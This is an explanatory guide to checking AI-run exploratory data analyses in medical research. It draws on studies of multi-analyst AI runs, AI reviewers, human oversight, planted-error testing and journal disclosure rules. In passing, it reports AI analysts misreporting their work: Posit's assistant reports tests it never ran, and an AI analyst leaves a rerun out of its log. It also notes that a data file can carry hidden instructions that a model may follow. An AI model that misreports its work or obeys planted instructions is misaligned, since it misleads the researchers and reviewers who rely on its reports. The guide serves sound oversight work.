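Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, scored accuracy separately from stability across repeat runs. They ran 15 model configurations 20 times each on simulated supply-chain records, from which the AI had to work out whose goods were faulty. The most accurate configuration, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy and 0.77 for stability. GPT-5.4 mini at a low setting had almost the same stability, 0.75, but its average accuracy was 0.003. A model that always scores zero counts as perfectly stable,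 and the published figures imply that this configuration scored zero in 19 of its 20 runs.

Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement. If one run counts 78 deaths in the lactate file and another counts 98, either at least one count is wrong or the counts measure different things. The reviewer can list the 20 patients the runs classify differently and check only those, instead of all 1,000.

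### Three studies with many AI analysts

Human analysts also disagree. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Three studies from 2026 repeated this kind of project with AI analysts, which make it cheap enough to run thousands of analyses.

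Bertran's team had four language models analyse the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a US survey on television news and political views. Each model received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but made its own decisions about cleaning, exclusions and adjustment. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). On the television question, even the runs that passed differed on the direction of the effect.

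The wording of the request also affected the results. Bertran and colleagues worded it in five ways, from calling the hypothesis probably false to demanding the strongest possible support for it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

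Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that stating a belief to AI analysts can be enough to influence their results. The study covered four topics: coffee and health (using NHANES data), immigration and support for the welfare state, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body-mass index. For each question, 20 AI analysts received one belief and 20 the opposing one, and all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each fitted 100 models over ten rounds, seeing the earlier results between rounds, and then chose one model to report.

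The analysts with a favourable view of coffee reported more favourable effects than those with an unfavourable view. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views that had already analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real relationship.

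The two studies probably differ on how much beliefs affect results because Miao's AI analysts had to keep searching. In the first round, the opposing sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they used each round's results to choose the next models, and grew again when they picked one to report. A researcher can limit this by fixing the main analysis before the AI analyst sees any results. But the plan has to cover more than the outcome and the exposure (the factor whose effect is under study), because fixing those two in advance left a similar gap on immigration.

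Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI analysts ten years of trading records for one stock-market fund and six questions about how the market had changed. On trading volume, those that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance in answers to the volume question. Neither group had miscalculated, since the question did not specify whether to measure volume in dollars or shares.

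### The choices behind the spread

| Study | AI analysts' runs | Choices that moved the results |
|---|---:|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | 4,946 | Number of adjustment variables, type of regression, calculation of standard errors, pooling of survey years |
| Miao and colleagues | 160 | For immigration: outcome, countries included, measure of immigration, adjustment variables, type of model |
| Gao and Xiao | 150 | Definition of the measure, logarithmic or ordinary scale, weighting of trades |

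Miao's team looked most closely at the immigration question, for which they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect. Analyses that used the share of residents born abroad were much less likely than others to give a positive effect (odds ratio 0.11), while those that used the yearly flow of migrants were much more likely to (odds ratio 5.3). A program given the list of choices, the sample size and the number of countries predicted the sign of the result with an AUROC of 0.92.

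Analysts of medical data face the same kinds of choice. Choosing between the foreign-born share and the yearly flow is much like choosing between all patients with diabetes and newly diagnosed ones. In the lactate study, an AI analyst could use each patient's first value or the highest of the stay, include or drop the untested patients, and adjust for blood pressure or not. If the plan doesn't specify any one of these, two competent runs can produce different results.

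The size of the spread in these three studies can't be assumed to apply to hospital data. None of them used hospital records, and analyses of a raw hospital export could also differ in how they handle duplicates and missing-value codes. The studies also used models older than the best now available.

Miao and colleagues propose using the spread to judge a reported result. To calculate their "m-value", they take the share of alternative analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. If 2 of 100 reasonable analyses give a hazard ratio at least as high as the published one, the m-value is 0.04, and a reader should ask why the researchers chose that analysis. Among the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random.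 The m-value depends on which analyses the AI proposes, so it cannot show that a result is wrong.

### AI reviewers

In Miao's study, a different company's model reviewed a summary of each reported analysis and passed 137 of 160 (86%), including many that reached opposite conclusions. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of them, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%).

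The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). On a measure that accounts for most reports passing, agreement between the AI and the human majority was moderate (0.52), and the human reviewers agreed with one another less (0.30).

In Gao and Xiao's study, general peer review by AI left the AI analysts' answers as far apart as before, although 42% of the analysts changed a measure after reading the reviewers' written comments. The analysts then saw the five top-rated reports, and many copied them. When measuring trading volume, 87% of those who had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars.

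AI reviewers seem to do better with a narrow task. Gao and Xiao later used AI to reanalyse ten published studies. One system wrote the code and another checked it against an approved list of analyses. The reviewer found five faults serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test would have produced a believable p-value.

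BenchGuard also gives the reviewer a specific comparison to make. Tu, Wang and colleagues built it to find faults in the tasks used to test AI systems (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026). Each task consists of an instruction, a reference program that produces the official answer, scoring rules and a software setup, and a language model looks for conflicts among these. The team tried BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks, 17 of which independent experts had already revised to correct 24 defects.

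| Rule for counting a defect as found | Defects exactly identified, out of 24 |
|---|---:|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 |
| At least three of the five models | 11 |
| At least two | 15 |
| At least one | 20 |

A majority vote did worse than the best model alone, because many defects were found by only one or two models. Combining every model's findings worked much better, but the models still missed some of the same defects. If their misses had been independent, all five together would have missed about one defect, but they missed four. The count of 20 depends on which language model judges whether a finding matches a known defect. With two other judges, the count was 19 and 17.

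The five models produced 383 findings, and 272 of them matched no known defect. A person could sort through these in under an hour. Most were minor or disputable, but 24 pointed to serious inconsistencies in five tasks. In one task, the reference program dropped two samples that were not mentioned in the instruction. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. The exclusion may have been justified, but someone familiar with the experiment would have to confirm that.

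Ambiguities that depend on conventions of the field were the hardest to catch. One task asked for a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, which looks for known biological pathways among a set of genes. The term can mean either of two standard methods, and the models noticed that something was unclear but did not pinpoint it. In another task, no model identified that "frequency ratio" was undefined. A reviewer that compares documents can find a contradiction between them, but a convention that specialists take for granted may not appear in any of them. In medicine, for example, "baseline creatinine" can mean the first value after admission or one from months earlier.

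A live study is harder to audit than a benchmark because it has no reference program and nobody knows the right answer. An AI reviewer can still compare the plan, the data dictionary, the code and the written result, and could notice, for example, that the code includes a variable the plan excludes. BenchGuard worked from a description of each dataset, so a similar audit would not find a patient whose death is missing from the file.

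An AI reviewer should also be a different model from the analyst. In Bertran's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and its runs failed the audit least often (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others). Its analyses may have been the best, or it may have audited them more leniently. The auditor also missed some of the rare reports that mixed up the direction of the effect. A short script then found these by comparing each estimate's sign with the hypothesis.

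### A second analysis by a different model

Having a second model redo the analysis from the raw data is a stronger check than having it review the first analysis, because it has to make every choice itself.

1. Store the first analysis where the second model cannot reach it. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, AI analysts found and copied one another's output until the researchers isolated them.
2. Start a fresh session with a model from a different company. Provide the raw file, the data dictionary and the question in neutral words, but leave out the cleaned file, the first code and the first result.
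3. Ask both models for the same counts: rows, patients, deaths and missing values after each step, then the final estimate with its unit.
4. Use a script to line up the two lists and mark every difference.
5. Have a person resolve each difference from the plan, the data dictionary or the original records. Do not ask the models to settle it between themselves, because one may just copy the other.
6. Correct the code and compare again, since one error can hide another.

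For the lactate file, the comparison might look like this:

| Count | First analysis | Second analysis | What the person finds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Patients after removing duplicates | 1,000 | 1,000 | No difference |
| Deaths | 78 | 98 | The first analysis kept outdated copies of 20 rows |
| Patients with a lactate value | 612 | 600 | The first counted twelve 999s as measurements |
| Patients in the lactate model | 540 | 600 | The first removed 60 real values above 5.2, along with the codes |

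Repeating the analysis with a different company's model is worthwhile because models from one family tend to make the same choices each time. Of the AI analysts running on Claude Sonnet, 87% chose one statistic to measure market efficiency, while every analyst running on Claude Opus chose another. Repeating the analysis with Opus alone would have suggested that there was no choice of statistic to make.

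The researcher can also give the second model the full statistical analysis plan. Disagreement then points to a coding error or a gap in the plan. When Bertran and colleagues supplied one human team's documented method for the football data, the AI analysts' estimates clustered around that team's result. If the second model gets only the research question, the comparison also tests choices that were written into the plan without much thought, but it produces more differences to resolve.

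Some differences have no clear answer, so a statistician has to settle them. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat their whole assessment of the ten published studies without seeing the first assessment. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six studies. On three others, they differed on which significance test to use. On the last, the second model never included a control for an existing trend, so 46% of its analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% of the first model's.

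The computing is cheap. Each of Miao's runs cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, and BenchGuard's five models audited all 50 tasks for under $15. Gao and Xiao's fuller assessments cost a median of $56 per paper and took about three hours of computing. Resolving the differences will usually cost more, because it takes the time of someone who knows the data. Using a second company's model on patient records may need separate permission. If the hospital refuses permission, a local open-weight model can do the second analysis.

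### Errors that both analyses share

Two models given the same wrong data dictionary will make the same mistake. If the dictionary says 1 means male when the hospital used 1 for female, both analyses will swap the sexes and still agree. They will also share an error if the dictionary gives the wrong unit for lactate, or if the export left out one ward's patients.

Models can also share a tendency that doesn't come from any document. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's AI analysts fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a method based on relative changes. The AI analysts' instructions may have encouraged this choice, but more runs would not have revealed the alternative.

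Agreement with a published result is also weak evidence, since the models may be reproducing the result from their training data. In pilot runs, some of Bertran's AI analysts repeated published findings instead of analysing the data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers could not test whether a result came from recall or independent analysis.

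To find an error that both models made, the researcher has to check their results against a source neither model used, such as the laboratory's original reports or the hospital's count of admissions and deaths.

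## How to organise human review and record it

A person has to check an AI-run analysis, but people miss errors too. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at how people check AI output, but none tested medical researchers checking an exploratory analysis. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so a medical team has to rely on evidence from similar tasks.

### How well people check AI output

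Telling reviewers to expect mistakes is not enough. Virk and Liu (2025, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*) recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight AI-run analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional TV company, reading a plain-language account of the methods and results without seeing the code. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

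The group did not find any flaw reliably, and all ten people missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to calculate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the time of year, which any marketer knows to consider. The group was better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, and nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast.

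This was a small group judging an older model, but a clinician who reads an AI analyst's summary without seeing the code is in much the same position.

Researchers who write code often check it lightly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 506 usable accounts, mostly from US universities, in which a researcher described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's work.

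| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Running the code does not reveal a silent error. Of the 121 accounts about handling data, such as merging tables and removing duplicates, 26 mentioned no check other than running the code. People with more programming experience did not report more or different checks.

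The researchers' confidence in their own checking was also unrelated to the checks they reported, but it rose with their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. A reviewer's assurance that an analysis looks right is therefore weak evidence. However, the researchers described their checks from memory, so some may have checked more than they wrote down.

People catch some serious mistakes. *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* reports a survey in which 29 of 41 users had come across a wrong answer that could have had significant consequences if missed. In one case, the model swapped the exposure and the outcome when interpreting an odds ratio. The survey could not count wrong answers that nobody noticed.

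An AI assistant may not help people find errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Teams in which ChatGPT led the work with little human oversight reproduced 37% of the results.

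Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI can do, and current systems would probably do much better. A better model might not fix the other problem, since people may look less carefully when they trust their assistant.

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) supports that explanation. They asked 162 members of the US public to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from popular-science articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third read an explanation by a second AI.

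The study reports the share of facts that people accepted (acceptance) and the share they judged correctly (accuracy). Because 30% of the facts were wrong, the share of wrong facts that people caught, shown in the last column, is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Facts accepted | Judged correctly | Wrong facts caught (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
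| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The explanations saved about 20 seconds per fact, but people who read them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because most facts were right and these readers accepted nearly all of the correct ones. They were just as confident as the other groups.

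Irons and colleagues instructed the second AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes refused to defend a wrong one. An AI told to look for faults might do less harm, and professional data curators might be harder to persuade. Still, asking an AI analyst to justify its data cleaning seems a poor way to check it.

### Expected numbers, rows and code

The reviewer should write down the expected counts and ranges before opening the output. Someone who sees a death rate of 8.1% first can easily think of reasons why it is plausible. For the careless analysis of the lactate file, the comparison might look like this:

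| Quantity | Expected | Source of the expectation | AI analyst's output |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Patients | 1,000 | Hospital's count of people admitted | 540 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 95 to 100 | Hospital's death records | 44 |
| Share who died | 8% to 12% | Earlier years | 8.1% |
| Highest lactate (mmol/L) | 15 to 25 | Laboratory | 5.2 or lower |

The death rate passes and everything else fails, so counts are more useful here than percentages.

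Next, the reviewer compares the original rows with the changed ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people caught most errors when they saw passages from the source, and the original rows are the equivalent for a dataset. It is better to ask the AI to "list the 40 removed copies next to the rows you kept" than to "explain why you removed these rows". The list should also include some rows that the code did not change.

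The reviewer then reads the code, starting with the lines that filter, merge, delete or replace data. The reviewer reads the AI analyst's written summary last, after forming an independent opinion of the analysis.

The layout of the summary can help reviewers notice flaws. In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed new participants AI answers broken into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed that only one price had been tested. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. On four of the eight tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show whether alternatives help, but separating the steps takes almost no effort.

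Finally, someone recalculates a few key figures without using the AI analyst's code. For the lactate study, the total number of patients, the total number of deaths and the number of deaths in each half of the lactate range would be enough. The reviewer can calculate all of them in a spreadsheet from the checked file. A second model can also repeat the analysis, as long as a person resolves any differences between the two analyses.

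Some of the researchers in O'Brien's study tested the code on data with a known answer. One made two small mock files whose correct result was easy to work out, and another used a small dataset with a known regression result. A test like this takes minutes to set up, and reviewers can rerun it whenever the code changes.

### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

A team can find out how many errors its reviewer misses by planting some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers this way by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Virk and Liu's human reviewers also had trouble spotting omissions, so a test set should include missing steps as well as wrong ones.

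For the lactate study, a colleague could copy the finished analysis and make changes such as these:

- Keep the older copy of a duplicate row in which the patient is still alive.
- Change "30 days or fewer" to "fewer than 30 days".
- Put a 999 back among the lactate values.
- Delete one exclusion from the list of patients removed.

The reviewer knows that the copy contains planted errors but not how many or where. Suppose the colleague plants 20, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 9 real errors. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of both. That implies about 9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which about 6 remain.

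Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. The true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between 11 and 25. The estimate will overstate the detection rate if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. Even so, a reviewer who finds 5 of 20 should not be the only person checking the analysis. The colleague keeps the list of planted errors and destroys the altered copy afterwards, so that no planted error ends up in the paper.

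### Dividing the work among three people

Few people can check every part of a medical analysis. In *Databot is not a flotation device*, a warning about its own AI assistant for exploratory analysis, Posit says users need background knowledge of the data, statistical skill and the ability to read code. Posit has seen the assistant report statistics for tests it never ran. A company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product, so the warning deserves some weight.

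In a medical study, these skills usually belong to different people. The data custodian is whoever looks after the dataset and knows how the hospital recorded and exported it.

| Person | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data custodian | Supplies the expected counts, the units, the meaning of every code and the dates on which any of these changed | Compares doubtful duplicates and a sample of changed rows with the original records |
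| Clinician | Defines the patients and the outcome in plain words, and sets the limits for possible values | Judges the extreme values and the wording of the clinical claim |
| Statistician | Fixes the unit of analysis, the main model and the handling of missing values | Compares the code with the plan and recalculates the key figures |

Each reviewer needs specific questions, because "Could these two rows be separate admissions?" is easier to answer than "Is this analysis sound?" Virk and Liu's participants often failed to use what they knew about marketing when it was presented in a technical description, and a clinician may have the same trouble with a page about imputation.

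The data custodian should also confirm where the file came from. Posit warns that a data file can contain hidden instructions that the language model may follow.

In most of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, the same person asked the AI for the code, ran it, inspected the result and decided whether to accept it. A small team may have to combine two of these roles, but someone other than the person who ran the AI analyst should do at least part of the review. Two people should judge the most important decisions separately, since even the doctoral-level reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study often disagreed.

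### The cost in time

For a short question on a clean file, checking the AI's work largely cancels the time that the AI saved. In Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, two experienced analysts each answered half of 239 data questions from scratch. Each spent about 120 hours, or roughly an hour per question. If a proper review also takes an hour, using the AI saves no time.

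A hospital export is different, because most of its rows need no individual attention. Comparing all 1,000 patients in the lactate file with their hospital records, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours. A review that concentrates on silent errors with large consequences might take about four:

| Task | Time |
|---|---:|
| Write down the expected numbers and settle the meaning of the codes | 1 hour |
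| Compare the 40 pairs of copied rows | 40 minutes |
| Check 20 of the 60 highest lactate values against laboratory records | 1 hour |
| Read the lines of code that filter, merge, delete or replace | 1 hour |
| Recalculate the key figures | 30 minutes |

These times are guesses, but a simple probability calculation supports the shorter review. Suppose the code has kept 20 outdated rows and lost those patients' deaths. A random sample of 50 patients from the whole file would miss all 20 about 35% of the time, while a random sample of 5 of the 40 copied pairs would miss the problem about 2% of the time. The reviewer finds the error faster by checking where the code made a choice.

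Software can catch crashes and wrong row totals, so reviewers should focus on decisions that change who is in the study, what counts as an outcome or what a code means.

Zeng and colleagues propose another way to reduce the reviewer's work. The AI analyst describes its workflow in words, and a second AI writes new code from that description alone. If the two results match, a person reviews the description and does not have to read all the code. In their tests on 1,032 questions, more reproducible analyses tended to be more accurate. However, the models they tested correctly answered, on average, fewer than a third of the questions from real scientific studies, so a reproducible analysis can still be wrong. The code that defines the cohort is short enough for a person to read anyway.

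Review takes less work when the team reuses the code. If the hospital sends a new export next year, the reviewers can keep the approved rules and check only new codes, changed counts and rows that do not fit the rules. Early checks also matter because people tire. One researcher in O'Brien's study admitted to reading less as the code grew more complicated and increasingly "just running the code and seeing what happens".

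### Why the final answer is not enough

A reviewer who has only the final answer cannot tell whether the right calculation produced it. In the lactate file, keeping each patient's last row gave the right death rate by luck, and it could give a wrong one after the next export.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* measured how often a model answers a database question correctly with a flawed query. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the same 100 questions under three sets of instructions and got 20, 22 and 24 right. A program then compared each query with a reference query. Of the 66 correct answers, 35 came from a query that failed the comparison, for example because it lacked a filter or joined tables the wrong way.

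The true share is probably lower than 35 of 66, because the program could also reject a valid query that it did not recognise as equivalent. The model was small and the setup deliberately simple, so the figure does not describe the best current systems.

The paper lists seven properties a record needs before anyone can audit it. Each of these invented records from the lactate study lacks one.

| Property | Example of a failure |
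|---|---|
| Explicit | The record gives a death rate but no definition of the patients |
| Executable | The team kept a description of the cleaning but no code |
| Valid column names | The code uses a column that is not in the file |
| Faithful to the question | The code keeps the last admission, but the question concerns the first |
| Repeatable | Someone overwrote the raw file, so a rerun gives different numbers |
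| Consistent with the answer | The code counts 98 deaths and the text reports 89 |
| Open to inspection | The team saved only the final table |

A record can have all seven properties and still describe an analysis of bad data. For example, if the hospital entered the wrong date of death, a reviewer using a perfect record would trace the result back to that wrong date.

The paper also recommends that the AI write down its intended calculation before it sees any values, so that it cannot fit the plan to the result. This rule cannot fully apply to exploratory analysis, because finding duplicates and outliers requires looking at the data. In those cases, the record should include why the AI looked at the values and how they changed the plan. The experiment did not test whether this rule reduces errors.

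### What to keep

The change log lists the altered rows and values. The rest of the record should let someone outside the team repeat the analysis and see who checked it.

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Every instruction in order, including follow-up questions and the boundary conditions |
| Model | Maker, name, exact version, settings and dates of use |
| Code and data | The final script, the versions of the software it used and an untouched copy of the raw file |
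| Exclusions | Patients and deaths remaining after each step, with the reason for each loss |
| Reruns | Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones, and the reason for choosing the final one |
| Review | The numbers expected in advance, who checked what, what they found and the score on planted errors |

The list of reruns has to come from the software's own log, because an AI analyst may leave out a rerun, as it did in the eye study.

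Prompts alone will not reproduce an analysis, because the same prompt can produce different code on another day and the company may withdraw the model. The saved script will normally give the same numbers each time. The prompts are still worth keeping because they show what the researcher asked for, including any leading questions that could have influenced the result.

Prompts, logs and printed rows may contain patient details, so they need the same protection as the data. The team may have to keep the full record inside the hospital and publish the code with a de-identified version of the log.

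### What journals require

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI. According to its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. Authors should describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and they remain responsible for everything it produced. Failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

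ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that the disclosure should name the tool and its purpose. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI use and to remember that some will not admit it. Editors and peer reviewers should get the authors' explicit permission before uploading a submitted manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality.

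Another new passage in ICMJE (2026) says that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and that editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. A research team can answer that question with a signed list of who checked what.

ICMJE leaves the method of checking to the authors. Other organisations ask for more detail:

- The European Association of Science Editors covers data cleaning by name. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) strongly recommends that authors disclose AI use in collecting, cleaning, analysing or interpreting data, either in the Methods section or in a separate declaration. The statement should ideally include evidence that the results are robust and steps for reproducing them.
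- The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and related medical journals, updated its policy in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) describes specific, mandatory disclosure in the Acknowledgment section. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) notes that authors remain responsible for the accuracy of all content.
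- A Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery is stricter. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires authors who used AI for analysis or code to report it in both the Abstract and the Methods, with the full prompt, the time and date, and the tool's version.
- The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals offers authors a form to fill in. ISMPP's *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing* asks for enough detail to reproduce any use of AI in the research methods. For help with the manuscript, it asks for the tool, version, maker, dates and purpose.

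The GAMER Statement is a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research. According to JournalMetrics, it covers AI use in the research itself. It responds to papers that left out the model version, the dates, the exact prompts, whether all the questions were asked in one session, and how the output was verified.

An analysis intended for a drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency, must also meet that agency's rules. The team should ask about those rules before the first run, because nobody can recover a prompt or a model version that the software did not save.

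A journal disclosure for the lactate study could read: "We used [model and version] between 2 and 13 March 2026 to write the code for cleaning and analysing the data, following rules we fixed in advance. The hospital's data manager checked all 40 duplicate records, and a clinician compared 20 of the 60 highest lactate values with laboratory records. A statistician read the code and recalculated the main results independently. The supplement contains the prompts, the code, the list of exclusions and a log of all runs."
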